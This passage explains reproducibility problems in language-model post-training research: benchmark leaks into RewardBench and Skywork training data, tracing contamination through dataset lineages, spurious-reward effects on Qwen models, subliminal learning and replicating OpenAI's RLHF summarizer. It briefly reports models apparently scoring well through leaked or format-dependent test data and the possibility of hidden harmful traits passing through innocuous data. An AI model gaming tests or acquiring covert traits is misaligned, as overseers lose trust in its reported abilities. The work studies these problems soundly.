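Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on some of the prompts in RewardBench, and that the model reproduced them when it had to invent a user's message. Meta could have done this without training on RewardBench itself, because some of the benchmark's LLMBar prompts came from Alpaca, a popular training set. Llama could have learned those from Alpaca or one of the many datasets derived from it, in which case the benchmark's makers had reused training data as test data.

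These explanations can each be right for different prompts. Settling the matter would mean searching Llama's unreleased training data.

#### Did the leak raise the scores?

Lambert described the contamination as unintentional, flagged the affected models on the leaderboard and published a copy of the data without the matching pairs. Skywork released its own cleaned version and replied that models retrained on it scored higher on RewardBench than the originals. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the retrained models' scores as 93.1% and 94.3%.

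The questions in RewardBench 2 are mostly new. On this benchmark, Malik and colleagues report 75.8% for the original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and 75.3% for its retrained version. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1%, and Liu and colleagues report 71.8% for its successor. If the leak had inflated the RewardBench scores, cleaning the training data should have lowered them more than it lowered the RewardBench 2 scores. The opposite happened, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

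The leak may have mattered little because only the prompts had leaked. RewardBench asks a reward model to choose between two given answers. The Skywork pairs contained Llama's answers to the same questions, ranked by another reward model, so they didn't show which of RewardBench's answers was the right choice. Some paraphrased questions may also have survived the cleaning, in which case the retrained models aren't a completely clean comparison.

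Even a harmless leak made the leaderboard harder to interpret, because so many entries had common origins. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the first Skywork release, or had been trained on very similar data.

### Testing for contamination without the data

Lambert could check the first Skywork dataset because it was public, but Skywork didn't release the data for its second series. Liu and colleagues describe collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source. People checked a small part, using the cleaned 2024 set as a starting point, and language models and reward models helped filter the rest. Skywork trained eight reward models on the remaining 26 million pairs. It also trained an 8-billion-parameter flagship, based on Llama 3.1, with 14 million more pairs.

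Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the flagship model's results suspiciously good. The model led on every benchmark in the comparison and raised the best score on RM-Bench from 86% to 96%. It also roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can choose the correct answer to difficult questions. This surprised Wang because a reward model scores an answer in a single step, whereas o3-mini can reason at length before answering.

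Wang, also the first author of HelpSteer2, tested for overfitting indirectly. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench are multiple choice and end with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This makes answers easier for a program to extract but doesn't affect whether they are correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the questions and the five-letter strings from the answers. Each answer still contained the chosen letter, so a reward model that judged the content should have done about as well as before.

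| Skywork reward model | Original | After the edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, 40 million pairs (flagship) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, second series | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first series, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first series, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

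The test has only 154 questions. The flagship chose correctly on 124 of them before the edit and 103 after, a net loss of 21, while the other models lost between seven and nine. The flagship went from nine questions ahead of the version trained on 26 million pairs to five behind it.

The difference between a loss of 21 and a typical loss of eight is suggestive but not conclusive. Wang reports only totals, so we can't tell how many verdicts changed in each direction. If every change was from right to wrong, and the two models' changes were independent, the difference of 13 has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{21+8} \approx 5.4$, which puts it about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If some verdicts also went from wrong to right, the standard error is larger and the evidence weaker. But all four comparison models fell by similar amounts, so a fluke in one of them is a less likely explanation.

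Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that Skywork trained on JudgeBench, because training data from elsewhere with the same five-letter instruction could have taught the flagship to rely on it. The edit also isn't completely neutral, since it lowered every model's score, perhaps because the repeated letters made the final answer easier to find. The test doesn't measure whether the models had memorised the underlying questions, which come from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. It also covers only part of one of the seven benchmarks.

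It is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that the flagship's advantage over its sibling on these questions depended on an irrelevant detail of their format. Wang wrote that the model had "possibly (but not definitively)" benefited from benchmark data. Outsiders can't establish much more without the training pairs, and Wang argues that this rewards developers for keeping data private.

Publishing the pairs wouldn't settle every case either. Wang points out that a search for shared words can miss a test question if a language model has paraphrased it, which is easy to do, or if its multiple-choice options have been shuffled. Editing the test, as Wang did, at least measures whether a model depends on the original form.

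### Following leaks through generations of datasets

Most training datasets derive from several earlier ones, so test questions that leak into one dataset can reach groups that have never heard of it. Researchers have begun to trace these connections automatically. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started from 70 well-regarded datasets and found 411 in their combined family tree. It found that some of these directly included benchmarks, which then passed into the datasets built from them.

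*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study from the same laboratory, started from 83 popular datasets and traced 430, with 971 links between them. For each dataset, AI agents read the documentation and any papers, blog posts and code repositories it mentioned. They extracted the names of the datasets it was built from, its "parents", and recorded the supporting text. Other steps merged different names for the same dataset, discarded any parent that was newer than its child, and sent doubtful links to people. The agents then repeated the process for every parent.

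The clearest case involves Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two training sets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, include problems taken directly from the benchmark. Li and colleagues report contamination rates of 79.48% and 57.97%, respectively. A third set, Caco-1.3M, did not use Omni-MATH directly, but it has a contamination rate of 37.95% because it drew on the other two.

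These percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training sets. A model trained on all of Caco-1.3M would be trained on more than a third of Omni-MATH's problems, but these make up a tiny part of the dataset's 1.3 million examples, so someone reading a random sample would probably miss them.

Li and colleagues found 19 datasets that contain leaked questions from five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks cover mathematics, science or coding. The fifth is TruthfulQA, so the leaks also affect a test that alignment researchers use.

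A family tree has an advantage over text matching because it links two datasets even if somebody rewrites every question. But it shows only where test questions *could* have leaked. The developers of a later dataset may have filtered them out, so researchers still have to compare the texts. Li and colleagues also rely on what developers wrote down, so they can't trace a source that nobody disclosed.

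The documented source of Skywork's Magpie prompts was a language model, not RewardBench or any other dataset, so a tree made only of datasets would have shown no path from the test to the training pairs. As developers use more model-written data, leaks through the training of the models that write it will become harder to trace unless those models' training data is public too.

#### Tracing individual questions

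In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced individual problems instead of whole datasets, using mathematics data for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They first looked for exact copies, then used a model that turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings. People checked the proposed matches. Huang and colleagues traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources.

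Huang and colleagues also compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked instances. Many differed from the test questions only in formatting, which was enough to get past simple filters. They counted only pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.90. In one pair that scored 0.90, both texts described the same number puzzle, but one had an added passage about a genie. They saw many more leaks at around 0.80, especially multiple-choice questions rewritten as open ones.

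Then they removed the leaked test questions from two datasets and retrained models of two sizes on each. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Dataset | With leaks | Leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | DeepScaleR | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DAPO | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | DeepScaleR | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | DAPO | 29.4 | 29.6 |

The average score rose slightly in all four cases, which suggests that cleaning doesn't hurt performance. But the average excludes MATH-500, which Huang and colleagues used to choose the best checkpoint from each run. MATH-500 scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three cases and rose by 2.9 in the fourth. Leaked questions may have slightly raised scores on this test before cleaning, but the differences could also be ordinary variation between runs.

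### How contamination fades and returns

Huang and colleagues removed leaks from the last stage of training. Leaks can also enter earlier, during pretraining, which a group that downloads a base model cannot control. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) deliberately created such a leak to see what happens to it.

The researchers took four base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3, ranging from 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each one on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the contaminated version, they placed five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short programming tasks) among the first 2 billion tokens. Each contaminated model was therefore trained on another 23 billion tokens that contained no further copies of the questions.

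At first, the contaminated models scored much higher than the clean ones, but the advantage shrank as training continued and was close to zero by the end. Someone who tested only the finished base models would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same post-training, with no leaked questions in it. Some models went through SFT and others through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The contaminated models again scored higher, generally by two to four points, so the extra pretraining had hidden the effect of the leak without erasing it.

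Some of this advantage might be real skill, since test questions are also good practice material. To find out, Kocyigit and Yildirim used a second test of the same ability that had not leaked. For mathematics, this was GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K questions. If $\Delta$ is the contaminated model's lead over the clean one, then

$$d = \Delta_{\text{GSM8K}} - \Delta_{\text{GSMPlus}}$$

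is the part of the lead that doesn't carry over to the new questions. A contaminated model that leads by four points on GSM8K and one point on GSMPlus, for example, has a $d$ of three.

After SFT, the contaminated models led almost entirely on the leaked tests, and $d$ grew with model size. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on the tests that hadn't leaked, and $d$ shrank as the models got larger. Reinforcement learning seems to have turned part of the gain from the leak into a more general ability. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect this happened partly because the leaked questions were of high quality and had the same layout as the test.

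The individual results are uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for two models that each score about 60%, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Most of the leads are no larger than this margin, which also leaves out differences between training runs. The pattern is more convincing than any single result because it appears in both model families and both subjects. Qwen2.5's original pretraining data may already have contained test questions, so the "clean" models may not have been entirely clean.

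The experiment didn't include DPO or reward models trained on human preferences, and its largest model was small. Real leaks may also involve paraphrases or many more copies. Still, the results suggest a risk for alignment researchers who compare training methods. Two methods can start from the same contaminated base model and use equally clean data, yet one may recover more of the leaked material and look better for that reason. A second test with new questions after post-training might reveal this, but testing the base model beforehand won't.

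### RewardBench 2 and new human prompts

Writing new questions is the most direct remedy. Malik and colleagues took this approach with RewardBench 2. Most of its prompts were previously unpublished and came from people's real conversations with AI systems, collected with users' consent through the WildChat project.

| Domain | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 495 | WildChat users |
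| Factuality | 475 | WildChat users |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing test of when models should refuse |
| Mathematics | 183 | WildChat users |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | WildChat users, with an added constraint |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 102 | Written by the researchers |

The users' prompts make up about 70% of the total. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 popular tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. A reward-model benchmark is useful if it predicts how well an assistant will do on other tests, and avoiding overlap also makes that prediction easier to judge. If the benchmark and the other tests share questions, a leak can raise both scores and make the prediction look better than it is.

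Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new test is also harder, since most of its questions offer four answers instead of two, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. It is more telling that scores on the two benchmarks correlate less closely for other developers' models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench, which can happen without any leaked questions.

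The new prompts also provide some evidence in Skywork's favour. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from its second series came top of RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, ahead of much larger models. Skywork published the series only about a month after the benchmark came out, so the questions had little time to enter its training data. However, this was the version trained on 26 million pairs, not the flagship that did badly in Wang's test.

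New prompts prevent leakage only until they are published. RewardBench 2 was clean when Malik and colleagues built it, but in June 2025 they released the questions and answers so that others could use and inspect them. Since then, anyone has been able to train on them, either deliberately or through a dataset that includes them. A high score from a reward model trained after the release is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from an older model. The safety questions need particular care because they draw on a test that was already public.

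Wang proposes keeping some benchmarks private, as the data company Scale AI does with its own leaderboards. This makes leaks much less likely, but outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or doubtful value choices, and they can't reproduce its scores without its owner's help. Wang also suggests using each reward model to train a copy of the same assistant, then testing the copies. That would measure what people want from a reward model, but it would take much more compute and still need test questions that the assistant hadn't seen.

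## Findings that hold for one base model and fail on another

A conclusion can hold only for the one model used, even when the training data is clean and the test is fresh. In the best-documented case, researchers trained a model on meaningless feedback and its mathematics score rose by more than 20 points. The same feedback did little for most models from other families, or made them worse.

### Rewarding answers at random

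The last training stage of Tülu 3 uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaces the reward model with a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and scores each one against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

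If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets $A \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, replacing the answer key with progressively worse reward signals. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

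| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The training was repeated on eight more general-purpose models. Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the coin-toss reward. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve or got worse unless the reward was informative.

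Qwen2.5-Math had become the standard model for testing new training signals. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often had no effect on the others, which someone who had tested only Qwen would have had no reason to suspect.

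### Why random rewards might help

When a coin toss decides the reward, the expected value of $A$ is zero for both right and wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews theoretical work predicting that a model trained on such rewards will only drift. A gain of 21 points therefore has to come from something already in the model or from a quirk of the algorithm.

#### Amplified habits

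Shao and colleagues think that training amplifies habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit of writing Python code and then making up the output, which it did in 65% of its MATH-500 answers because it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. After training on random rewards, it used code 95.6% of the time.

They also induced the habit directly by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code isn't the whole explanation, however. When they rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python, the first model still gained as much on MATH-500 as it had from the original wrong-answer reward.

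The proposed explanation for why random rewards favour some habits over others is clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves a probability in one round. Rewards stop affecting a token once it has become 20% more likely than it was, and penalties stop affecting it once it has become 20% less likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through two cases. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping pushes it back from both. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push it up but never down, and common habits become more common.

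In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present this as the explanation, but their test supports it only partly. Runs without clipping failed to reproduce the gain over 650 steps, but in further runs with other random seeds, scores went up or down by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it, which is almost the reverse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit, but not that clipping amplifies it.

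#### Memorised answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and prompted it to complete the rest.

| Model | Test | Completed the problem exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (newer) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
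| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench (newer) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model is very unlikely to reproduce the missing 40% of so many problems word for word unless it trained on them. To test whether this explains the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained on those. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model.

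That experiment changed more than the leak, though. The new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these, even if nothing had leaked.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that, during training, the model assigned increasing probability to the right answers on MATH-500 but decreasing probability to the full text, questions included. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. They also traced the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers, and could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by scaling certain neurons there, so memorisation plays a causal part in some of the gains. Their tests found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so moving to the next model in the family doesn't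 avoid the problem.

#### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help any model that is already good at a task. They report gains for QwQ-32B and for a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model. The Llama result is weak evidence against memorisation because, they say, both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. They also report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, gained little, although Shao and colleagues saw it improve after a slow start.

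Their theory has a gap as well. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are right, they calculate that random rewards cost the right answers an expected

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

compared with correct rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right. Chen and colleagues deal with this by separating the loss into rewarded mistakes and unrewarded successes, and the share due to rewarded mistakes shrinks as models improve. This may explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards. It doesn't explain why they *improve*, since the average push towards right answers is still zero.

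Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Mirage or Method?*. They looked for tasks that models could already do fairly well but had not memorised. One was Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical symbols. Neither model could reproduce the rest of a puzzle when given part of it. The table compares Operation with MATH-500 and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks that suited both models less well.

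| Model | Test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BBH | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |

Random rewards helped Llama on Operation, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen and doesn't require a leaked test. Ordinary accuracy predicts poorly where the effect will appear, because Qwen started lower on Operation than on BBH. Wu, Wang and colleagues instead measure how often at least one of several attempts is right. By that measure, a model is "good" at a task if it can already produce the right answer, which makes this explanation similar to the one about habits. A model can also produce answers it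 has memorised. The disagreement is largely about what Qwen2.5-Math had already learned, which probably included both a useful habit and memorised solutions.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow field the model knows well, but degrade its abilities when the prompts are broad.

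### Two checkpoints and identical answers

Qwen and Llama differ in their data, design and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from throughout its training, which allow a much closer comparison. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, with one of the same size and architecture from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which uses more selective and task-focused data.

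Each checkpoint answered newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to these answers, then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. Within each set, the checkpoints received the same answers and rewards, and their LoRA adapters started from the same values. The team ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
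|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards, and the test problems were new, so better answers, luckier rewards and memorised questions can't explain the difference. The later checkpoint's 5 billion tokens of extra training must have changed the model itself. This weakens Chen and colleagues' account, which relies on the quality of a model's own answers.

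One run can account for most of an average gain. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, while all 16 runs together gained about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The fourth row is more convincing because no run gained more than 43.5 points, which means at least six must have improved to produce that average.

The effect also varied between checkpoints. When Mao and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning with fresh answers, random rewards raised the later checkpoint by 26.8 points on average. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the same 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. A group that downloaded a neighbouring checkpoint could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model.

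In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts raised one checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. The questions contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have made existing skills easier to use. They accept that this change could be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

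### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass a preference to another model through data unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. The effect depended on the base model, appearing when the two models shared one.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original design:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
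2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 phrasings and 100 answers to each.

If the student now names the teacher's animal more often, it must have learned the preference from the numbers. A student might pick up a harmful trait the same way, and a person reading the training data would find nothing wrong. One proposed reason is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. A student with the same weights as its teacher has the same entanglements.

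Cloud's group found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen by changing the rank of the LoRA correction, which sets how many numbers training can adjust. They also changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen students mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% of the time for the untrained model.

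| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | "You are Qwen..." | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen..." | "You are ChatGPT..." | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are ChatGPT..." | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are Qwen..." | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Changing only the names of the model and its developer in the test prompt lowered the figure from 97.9% to 0.9%. The best LoRA rank varied by animal (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and the effect never appeared for dolphins. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. They found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

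They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings. This is convincing for the open models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT results have the same cause. An effect limited to LoRA would still matter to most small groups, because LoRA is what they can afford.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, reach a broader result with a different measure, the change in probability of each of 30 possible answers. They trained students from five open models (two Qwen models, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2). The probabilities of related answers rose together. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait did.

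The two papers' results on Llama conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and Zhong measure the change in log probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% counts as much as one from 10% to 40%. The smaller rise would barely show up in Nief and colleagues' test, which counts what the model writes. A weak statistical trace therefore seems common across model families, while a visible change in behaviour depends on the model and the settings. Zhao and Zhong used rank-8 LoRA in their main experiments, so they did not test whether the trace survives full fine-tuning.

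Every teacher and student in their study started from the same checkpoint, and they leave transfer between different models to later work. Most of the datasets described earlier don't meet that condition. Zephyr, for instance, is a Mistral model trained on dialogues from GPT-3.5. But collecting preference data from the model being trained, which is good advice for other reasons, creates the shared starting point that subliminal learning seems to need.

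### What a reward model keeps from its starting point

A reward model also starts as a language model, and preference training may not remove everything that model had learned. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the score gaps on the training pairs. If two reward models fit the same pairs equally well, but none of those pairs compares a tactful answer with a frank one, the loss does not make them agree on such a comparison. Their scores will depend partly on how each starting model represented the two styles.

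In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the same preference data produced quite different reward models depending on whether training began from Ai2's or Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models trained from two unrelated base models could differ at least as much.

This is evidence that reward models inherit something from their base models, but accuracy scores don't show whether they inherit values. To test this, researchers could train reward models from several base model families on identical preference pairs, then compare how they score answers that differ in a value the pairs don't settle. They should also check whether each reward model leans the same way its base model did before the training. If it does, a group that switches base models may change what its assistant learns to value, even if the preference data stays the same.

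### When a finding counts as general

Shao and colleagues recommend testing on diverse models, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues recommend the same along with uncontaminated tests. Neither gives a number, but some simple statistics help. If a finding holds in all of $k$ independently chosen model families, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

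If a finding holds in all three model families tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across families is still 63%. With five families, the bound is 45%. Ruling out a failure rate above 20% would take 14 families with no failures, more than most groups could assemble. Three to five families is a reasonable minimum for noticing that a result depends on the model, but it can't justify a claim about language models in general, so it is better to name the models tested.

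Several models from one family add much less than their number suggests. They share pretraining data, and with it any memorised tests and odd habits. If the results of $n$ related models have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Four Qwen models with a correlation of 0.8 amount to about 1.2. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding about AI judges, in which nine leading models had the value of about two independent votes.

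Model names do not always show how models are related. Chen and colleagues describe their results as covering the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families, but QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Tülu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Skywork's best-known reward model all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Before counting models as separate tests of a finding, researchers need to trace each one to its base model and to any teacher model whose answers it learned from.

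Adding controls can matter more than testing another model. For a new training signal, the easiest control is to train the same model with a random reward and change nothing else. If the new signal doesn't beat the random reward, any gain is weak evidence that the signal itself helps. Training with a correct reward is just as useful a control when the new signal fails. Early OLMo 2 checkpoints barely improved even when Mao and colleagues rewarded right answers, so a new method's failure on those checkpoints wouldn't count against it.

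A fair comparison also requires testing the untrained model with a prompt that suits it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default one, nearly as much as random rewards did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to what it could already score without its chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with worked examples, which requires no training.

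Repeated runs are essential when one run out of 16 can account for nearly all of the average gain. For fine-tuning effects, researchers should also vary the rank and the system prompt, and train all the weights at least once. Researchers saw the limits of emergent misalignment from insecure code only after testing more seeds and more models.

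## Why released parts may not be enough to reproduce a result

Before a group can test a published result with more seeds or another base model, it has to get the original experiment working. The paper and the released data are often not enough, because papers leave out details that matter and some of the parts change or disappear.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization is a good test case because OpenAI released its human comparisons, its code and a trained model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure, from SFT to reward modeling to PPO. They used OpenAI's data but trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so strictly speaking this was a replication.

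The reproduction largely worked. Larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and OpenAI has retired the judge model.

Huang and colleagues trained each size with four random seeds, and two of the smallest models failed. The reward model scored their summaries highly, but GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The failed models had started leaving out the spaces between words. A group that did only one run might have got one of these models and concluded that the method doesn't work at that size.

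The paper lists more than 20 details that affect the result. Several come from OpenAI's code or from the behaviour of its released model.

| Detail | What the rebuilt version does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| End of a summary | Uses separate markers for the end of the text and for padding | With one shared marker, a model may not learn to stop |
| Long posts | Drops the last paragraph if a post exceeds 512 tokens | A simple cut could end the post in mid-sentence |
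| Unfinished summaries | Gives them a fixed score of −1 | The reward model learned to score only complete summaries |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) | Turns it off | It makes the probabilities that PPO compares unreliable |
| Reward model's final layer | Starts with weights whose spread is $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the model's width | OpenAI's paper omits the square root, which would make the spread about 45 times smaller at a width of 2,048 |

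Some of these are educated guesses. Huang and colleagues inferred the −1 rule from related code and from OpenAI's released model, which always finished its summaries within 48 tokens. They also assumed that OpenAI went through the dataset's 116,722 posts about 8.6 times, because it trained on a million summaries.

A small choice about the end-of-text marker can spoil an experiment. Texts in a training batch must have equal lengths, so the program pads the short ones and leaves the padding out of the loss. Many programmers reuse the end-of-text marker as padding. The table shows which parts of an invented summary, "Dog ate my passport", then count towards the loss.

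| Setup | Dog | ate | my | passport | End marker | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared marker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the same token marks both padding and the end of a summary, the model is not trained to stop, so it often writes until it reaches the length limit. During PPO, those summaries all score −1, however good they are. The SFT loss may look normal throughout because it leaves out the end token.

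Other details change the win rate without changing the quality of the summaries much. OpenAI's older code has an optional step that divides each batch of rewards by its standard deviation. Models that Huang and colleagues trained with this step wrote shorter summaries and won less often, but among summaries of similar length they did about as well. Two careful groups could therefore report different win rates because only one used this step.

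The released data has gaps in its documentation too. OpenAI's comparisons come in numbered batches with little explanation. The smallest reward models matched people's choices on 50.8% of pairs in one batch and 77.1% in another, and outsiders have no good way to find out why.

### A dispute over misleading answers

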